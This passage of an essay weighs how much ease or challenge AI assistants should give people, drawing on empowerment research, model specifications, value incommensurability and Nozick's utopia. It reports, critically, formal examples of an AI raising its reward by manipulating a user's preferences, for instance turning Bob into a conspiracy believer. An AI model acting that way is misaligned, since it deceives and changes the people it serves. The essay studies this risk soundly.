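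Counting options can also favour useless ones. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, imagine a person with four possible goals and three turns. One robot blocks all four goals but gives her a board of seven switches that affect nothing she cares about. Each turn she can flip one switch or none, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 sequences, or 9 bits. Another robot freezes the switches and lets her reach any of the goals. She can reach one of four goals on one of three turns or do nothing, so there are 13 sequences, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would give her the switches and block her goals.

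Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with another measure, how likely she would be to achieve each goal if she pursued it. The helpful robot scores better on this measure, but the score is highest when she is certain to succeed at everything. A designer who wanted to leave her some challenge would have to include it in the goals. The framework allows this, since a goal can specify how she achieves something as well as what she achieves. "Finish the novel without the AI writing any of it" could be one of her goals, and the AI could make her more likely to achieve it only by helping her become a better writer or giving her more time. But someone would still have to decide to include that goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of the measures is a safe objective by itself.

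Increasing one person's options can also reduce somebody else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that moved boxes around a small grid to empower one user while a bystander pursued her own goals. Compared with an assistant that wasn't trying to help the user, this one reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the grids, depending on the conditions. The grids are artificial, but the researchers give a familiar example of an assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so that the rest of the team can't find one, even though nobody decided that this should happen.

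### What developers tell their models

AI companies already have to answer a small version of the question, because their models must respond in some way when a student asks for an essay. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, describes the character Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. Anthropic uses the document in training but warns that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals".

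The January 2026 version comes closest to reflective endorsement. Under it, Claude should not flatter people or encourage them to rely on it when this isn't in their interest. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who needs a piece of code may not want a lesson in programming, but if she has said she wants to improve, Claude should take that into account. Claude has to judge what she would endorse, often from a few lines of text, and a request for a working program looks much the same from a busy accountant as from a student who will fail her exam if she doesn't practise.

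OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which gives more weight to who issued an instruction. In an example from the first version, published in 2024, a business sets up the model as a maths tutor that gives hints but not full answers. The student tells it to ignore this and solve the problem. The model is supposed to keep giving hints, because the business's instructions outrank the student's. Here a school or software company sets the difficulty and the learner can't lower it, much as if the learner had committed to it in advance. Without such an instruction, the model has to work out from the conversation whether the student needs a full solution. In 2025 OpenAI also added guidance against encouraging people to isolate themselves or depend emotionally on the model.

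Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, puts human control above finishing a task. Under the draft, a model should fail at its task if it could succeed only by working around the rules. This partly answers Sparrow's objection, since people could stop the system, but being in control of an AI is different from having something hard to do. For example, a woman with complete control over her assistant can order it to write her whole novel. Whether it should first ask if she would like to try the opening herself depends on what she wants the novel for.

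## Why no single balance is right

No single balance of ease and challenge suits everybody, or even one person all the time. A woman may be glad if an AI fills in her tax return and annoyed if, the same afternoon, it finishes the chapter she is writing. Some of the reasons for this would disappear if the AI knew its users better, but others would remain however much it knew.

### Results and activities

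Yudkowsky imagines someone who has spent twenty years working on a cure for cancer, learning new skills and making friends, when an alien superintelligence offers to sell her a finished cure for thirty dollars. He thinks she should take it at once, because a single patient's suffering outweighs any fun she could have had solving the problem. Yet he wouldn't want an AI to choose him as the winner of a race. A cure is meant to make people better, whoever finds it, while the point of a race is mostly to run it.

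He describes this as the difference between valuing a state of the world and valuing a process that takes time. One of his readers objected that memories are part of the present state, so anyone who values a process could just as well value having the right memories. But policy B would give the novelist exactly those memories, and if she cares about the years of writing, she wants those years to have happened.

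Many tasks matter both for their results and to the person doing them. A proof can be useful to engineers and also be one a mathematician hoped to find herself. When other people badly need the result, their need should come first. An AI that held back a cure to preserve researchers' sense of purpose would be letting patients die. When nobody else needs the result, the AI can ask whether the person would be pleased or disappointed to find the job already done. A general setting for how hard someone's life should be would get many tasks wrong, which is a reason to set the difficulty task by task.

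### Two people and one level of difficulty

People who want the same activity can still want different levels of challenge from it. One of Yudkowsky's readers wrote that a game is only really fun after a player has failed at it repeatedly and then become good at it. Another was happy to be idle now and then.

A simple model, with made-up numbers, illustrates what a shared level could cost people. Difficulty, *d*, runs from 0 to 1, and the chance of success is 1 − *d*. Success is worth 10*d*, so harder things are worth more. Failure costs *F*, which depends on how badly the person takes it and what else she loses. The expected value of the challenge is:

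10*d*(1 − *d*) − *Fd*

This is highest when *d* = (10 − *F*)/20. The best difficulty is therefore 0.4 for someone who gets over failure easily (*F* = 2) and 0.1 for someone who takes it very hard (*F* = 8).

| Difficulty | Value if *F* = 2 | Value if *F* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no challenge) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 1.375 | −0.125 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | −0.8 |

If both people have to accept the same setting, 0.25 gives the highest total and is halfway between their best levels. But the second person would be better off with no challenge at all.

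The AI could also help her without making the task easier. If it reduced the harm failure would do her from 8 to 2, perhaps by making sure she wouldn't also lose the flat if her book were rejected, the best difficulty for her would rise from 0.1 to 0.4. Some people who seem to want an easy life may only want failure to do them less harm.

The model works even if challenge isn't good in itself. Its numbers could stand for happiness alone, so a hedonist has the same reason to reject a single level of challenge for everyone.

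### The same person later

Suppose the person with *F* = 2 practises until she fails half as often at every level. Her best difficulty rises from 0.4 to 0.9. But if her skill stays the same and repetition halves the value she gets from success, her best difficulty falls to 0.3. People need harder tasks when they have improved, but may need different tasks when they are bored. Another of Yudkowsky's readers enjoyed an online role-playing game for about a year, while there was still a world to explore, and then began writing scripts so that bots could do the dull parts. Making the monsters stronger probably wouldn't have made those parts less dull.

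What people want also changes with age. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research suggesting that novelty and social approval matter especially to adolescents, while older people give more weight to close relationships and emotional stability. A woman who wanted hard problems at twenty may want quiet evenings at seventy, so an AI shouldn't treat her early choices as permanent.

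The assistant shouldn't treat every change of mind as lasting, either. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, lasting commitments and abstract values. If the novelist asks for an easy way out because she is tired and hungry, only her short-term wants have changed, and they will probably change back once she has eaten and rested. If she has gradually lost interest in fiction over three years, her commitments have changed too, and the assistant should stop reminding her about the book.

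### Goods without a common scale

An AI could know all this and still face a choice that more information wouldn't settle. The model measured the value of success and the harm of failure on one scale. If achievement and happiness are both good in themselves, there may be no single scale for comparing them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good. Philosophers test for this by slightly improving one option. Suppose a woman compares three years of writing a difficult novel with three years in an easy, sociable job, and judges that neither is better. If they were equally good, any improvement to the job, such as an extra week's holiday, would make it the better choice. If she still doesn't think the job is better with the extra week, the original options weren't equally good. Joseph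 Raz made the same argument about a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist.

The test doesn't prove that the options are incommensurable, because one life may be better even if she doesn't know enough to see it. An AI that could predict both lives might be able to tell her which. John Broome and others explain the result by vagueness instead. If a man is a borderline case of baldness, counting his hairs won't settle whether he is bald. In the same way, there may be no definite answer to which life is better, even for someone who knows everything about both.

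In *The possibility of parity* (2002), Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. One of her examples, a career in accounting compared with one in skydiving, is close to the choice between ease and challenge. On her view, the novel and the easy job could be on a par, so that adding a week's holiday to the job wouldn't make it the better option, but a large enough improvement would.

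Chang argues that such options are comparable by considering whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. She imagines a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, in which each is slightly less creative than the one before. The last is clearly less creative than Mozart, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks a small difference in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable. Working back up the series one sculptor at a time, she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. *Parity and Comparability* (2016) objects that her principle about small differences may assume what she is trying to prove, since it leaves very little room for incomparability.

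The novelist can choose before philosophers settle this. On one common view, a choice is justified as long as no other option is better, so she may reasonably pick either life. If she later misses the one she gave up, she hasn't necessarily chosen badly. James Griffin points out that someone who clearly prefers vanilla ice cream can still feel she has lost something by not having chocolate.

But she could go wrong by switching too often. Suppose she starts the novel, and the assistant offers her a slightly worse version of the easy job. Neither option seems better, so she switches. Then it suggests a novel slightly less promising than her first, and she switches again. Each decision looked reasonable, but she has given up a good novel for a worse one. An assistant that reopened the question every week could cause this without ever recommending an option worse than the one she had at the time.

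Chang says that when reasons don't settle a choice, a person can create a new reason by committing to an option. Broome thinks people may change their minds but should then disown the earlier choice. Either view supports an assistant that helps the woman choose and then stick to her choice unless something important has changed.

### Preferences that the AI changes

The AI may also have influenced which life she committed herself to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem formally. Developers usually train an AI to maximise the score from one fixed reward function, which is supposed to represent what people want. In the model, the score for each action depends on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can change, so the AI can raise its score by changing the person.

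In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, and each one he sees after that scores 100. After three, the total is 100, so an AI that adds up his reactions and plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

Sticking to what the person wanted at the start can also go wrong. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, a character adapted from Parfit, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it won't make him happy. His AI could motivate him to become a poet, but he would then hate being one. An AI that followed his original ambition would keep encouraging him anyway. Policy D could fail in the same way if the AI never checked whether the woman still wanted to write.

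Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences the AI should follow, and find a weakness in each.

| What the AI tries to satisfy | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | It gains by making her easier to please |
| Her preferences at the end | It can do anything to her that she ends up approving of |
| Her preferences at the start | It may lock them in, or leave her as miserable as Derek |
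| The preferences she would have developed without the AI | It can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
| Her preferences at each moment, without changing how they develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Her preferences at the next step only | It is less capable, and can still influence her, for example with clickbait |
| One set of preferences that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and pursuing it may still change her for the worse |
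| Every set of preferences she might come to have, so that none would favour having no AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The last answer is a good standard for irreversible changes. But it could also forbid a lot of ordinary teaching, because a pupil who never came to like the subject might have preferred to be left alone.

The model can't be used to distinguish teaching from manipulation either. Carroll and colleagues point out that the AI's influence can look desirable if Bob's story is told differently with the same numbers. A coach who turns a reluctant writer into a keen one might produce those numbers too. To tell the two apart, someone has to look at how the change came about, such as whether the coach was honest, and whether the new preference is a good one.

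Today's assistants could change users' preferences without any long-term plan. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalised assistants try to satisfy the preferences they currently infer, so they don't allow for changes in the user or in society. Suppose an assistant notices that a student usually asks for answers, and starts offering them before she asks. If getting answers makes people quicker to give up, as the experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest, she will ask for even more, and the assistant's guess about her will look increasingly accurate.

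Asking the novelist what she wants doesn't fully solve the problem, because her answer can depend on how the question is worded. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people like a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the figures are equivalent. Similarly, "Shall I save you the trouble?" and "Would you like to write the ending yourself?" offer her the same choice but may well get different answers.

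Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers should regulate how AIs influence preferences instead of treating those preferences as fixed. They want people's values to develop through good information, without manipulation, and in ways people endorse on reflection. These are sensible aims, and comparing assistants would help developers check whether they are meeting them. If similar people start out wanting the same things, and only the users of one assistant stop wanting to make an effort, that assistant is probably responsible.

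### The case for a single answer

A hedonist can say that most of this only shows that different means suit different people. For her, the right difficulty for anyone is whatever leads to the most happiness, and 0.4 and 0.1 both come from applying that rule. She doesn't need the idea of parity, since the job with the extra holiday is better if it brings more happiness. She also has no objection in principle to changing people's preferences. If Pearce's proposal worked, failure might hurt so little that the exact level of difficulty hardly mattered.

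These advantages make hedonism easier to apply, but no more likely to be true. The scale may also be less simple than it looks. If pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, as Mill thought, even two lives that contain only pleasure could be incommensurable.

Whether the hedonist is right also matters a great deal. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) points out that theories of well-being now have similar practical implications, because money, education and health benefit people according to all of them. Those implications are likely to differ for a civilisation that can design minds. An objective list theorist may think that a future filled with blissful beings who have no autonomy and never grow has lost almost everything of value, while a hedonist may think that a future filled with striving and achievement has wasted most of its resources.

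Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a designer is 60 per cent sure of hedonism and that value is proportional to the resources spent on the right thing. If she spends everything on bliss, she has a 60 per cent chance of getting all the possible value and a 40 per cent chance of getting almost none. If she splits the resources equally between bliss and achievement, she gets about half whichever theory is true. Bliss has the higher expected value, at 0.6 compared with 0.5, but a cautious designer might still prefer the certain half, even though it guarantees that the future falls well short of what was possible.

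Fixed rules are also predictable and harder to abuse, which are practical reasons to favor them whether or not hedonism is true. An AI that adjusts to each user has to learn who takes failure badly, and a company could use that knowledge to keep people hooked while claiming to give each person what suits them.

The two-person model gives a rough idea of how good the AI's judgement must be. With the right level for each person, the total value is 1.7, compared with 1.25 at the shared level. But if the AI confuses the two people, the total is −0.1. It therefore has to identify people correctly more than three quarters of the time to do better than the shared level.

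A simple rule can do nearly as well as perfect personalisation in this example. If the difficulty is always 0.4 but anyone may decline, the first person gets 1.6 and the second declines and gets 0. The AI doesn't need to know anything about either of them. However, the second person misses the small challenge that would have suited her, and she has to know herself well enough to decline. Still, this is a good argument for fixed rules on how an AI offers help, such as always being honest about it and letting people refuse, even if the difficulty varies.

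### What most views rule out

Some settings can be wrong even if no single one is best. Even if Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par, the last sculptor in Chang's series is worse than both. Similarly, an AI can give people lives that are worse than both a good easy life and a good hard one.

A balance is most clearly wrong when it gives someone less happiness and less achievement than she could have had. An app that keeps her scrolling for hours through things she neither enjoys nor learns from does this, and no way of weighing the two goods can justify it.

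Most views also rule out secretly giving someone a task she can't complete. In the model, such a task has *d* = 1 and is worth −*F*. A perfectionist may see some value in the attempt, but could find her another task that uses the same abilities and gives her a chance of success. Making someone ill to build her character is worse, since illness isn't even a challenge.

Secretly making people easier to please is a more contested case. Hedonists may approve if those people end up happier, and so may anyone who thinks well-being is getting whatever one wants at the time. Perfectionists, most objective list theorists and those who count only well-informed desires have reasons to object. So do people who care about consent, whatever they think about well-being. Given this disagreement, an AI shouldn't make such a change on its own initiative.

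### Nozick's framework for utopia

People who disagree about the remaining settings could live by different ones. In *A Framework for Utopia*, the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick asks readers to imagine Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso, Buddha, Frank Sinatra and their own parents all living in the same utopia. He asks whether life there should be serene and secure or full of adventure and danger, and he cannot believe that one answer would be best for all of them.

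His utopia is therefore a framework in which people form communities, try them out and leave the ones they dislike. A minimal state stops communities from attacking one another and protects people's right to leave. Nobody may force a way of life on outsiders. One town might let an AI do everything, while another might use it only for medicine. A community can also set strict rules for its own members, so a town could ban using AI to write, just as a commune can require everyone to share.

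Nozick thinks this arrangement would be useful even if one kind of society were best for everyone, because nobody could work out what it was just by thinking. He compares the attempt to cavemen planning the best society for all time. He proposes trying many societies and dropping the ones that fail. That would also produce some of the evidence about ease and challenge that short experiments can't provide, although people who chose an easy town would already differ from those who chose a hard one.

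One community's choices can still make life worse for another. For example, if a town of mathematicians gave up AI, AIs elsewhere would still solve their open problems before they did. Bader explains in *The framework for utopia* that the framework can in principle satisfy everyone's preferences about their own community, but not about other people's. He also warns that people may stay in a community because moving is too expensive or because someone is forcing them to, so a stable community isn't necessarily a good one.

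An AI could also make people stay by changing what they want. Nozick starts from a thought experiment in which people imagine ideal worlds whose inhabitants can leave for better ones. Bader notes that nobody may specify the inhabitants' preferences, because otherwise a creator could make any world count as a utopia by making everyone in it love it. An AI that shaped the preferences of its town's residents would break this rule in real life.

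Even when nobody interferes, leaving a community can be hard for someone who has roots and friends there, as Nozick accepts. He suggests that people could join on condition that the community compensates them if it changes. But his state is not allowed to redistribute money between communities, so someone without such a contract might be unable to afford to leave. The state also can't impose a waiting period on people who want to join. Someone could therefore enter a town of permanent bliss on the day she first heard of it, and her right to leave would not protect her if the bliss removed any wish to use it. Nozick accepts such consequences, since he thinks a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. Anyone who doesn't accept that has a good reason to require a waiting period before irreversible changes.

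Children can't choose where they grow up. Nozick says they must learn about the alternatives, but doesn't say how. *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* considers a law requiring basic education, but prefers to let neglected children sue their parents or community leaders when they grow up. The threat of a lawsuit might deter some parents, but damages come too late for a twenty-year-old who can't read, and she may not know that she can sue. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2021), a review of Chandran Kukathas's book *The Liberal Archipelago*, supports stepping in sooner when a community refuses children medical care. It warns that without regulation or a real ability to leave, a society of separate communities could become a "mosaic of tyrannies".

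In a town where an AI does everything, children might know about other ways of life but be unable to live them, because they have never had to cook, argue or finish anything by themselves. Adults can reasonably choose a life without difficulty, but their children need enough practice at hard things to be able to leave.
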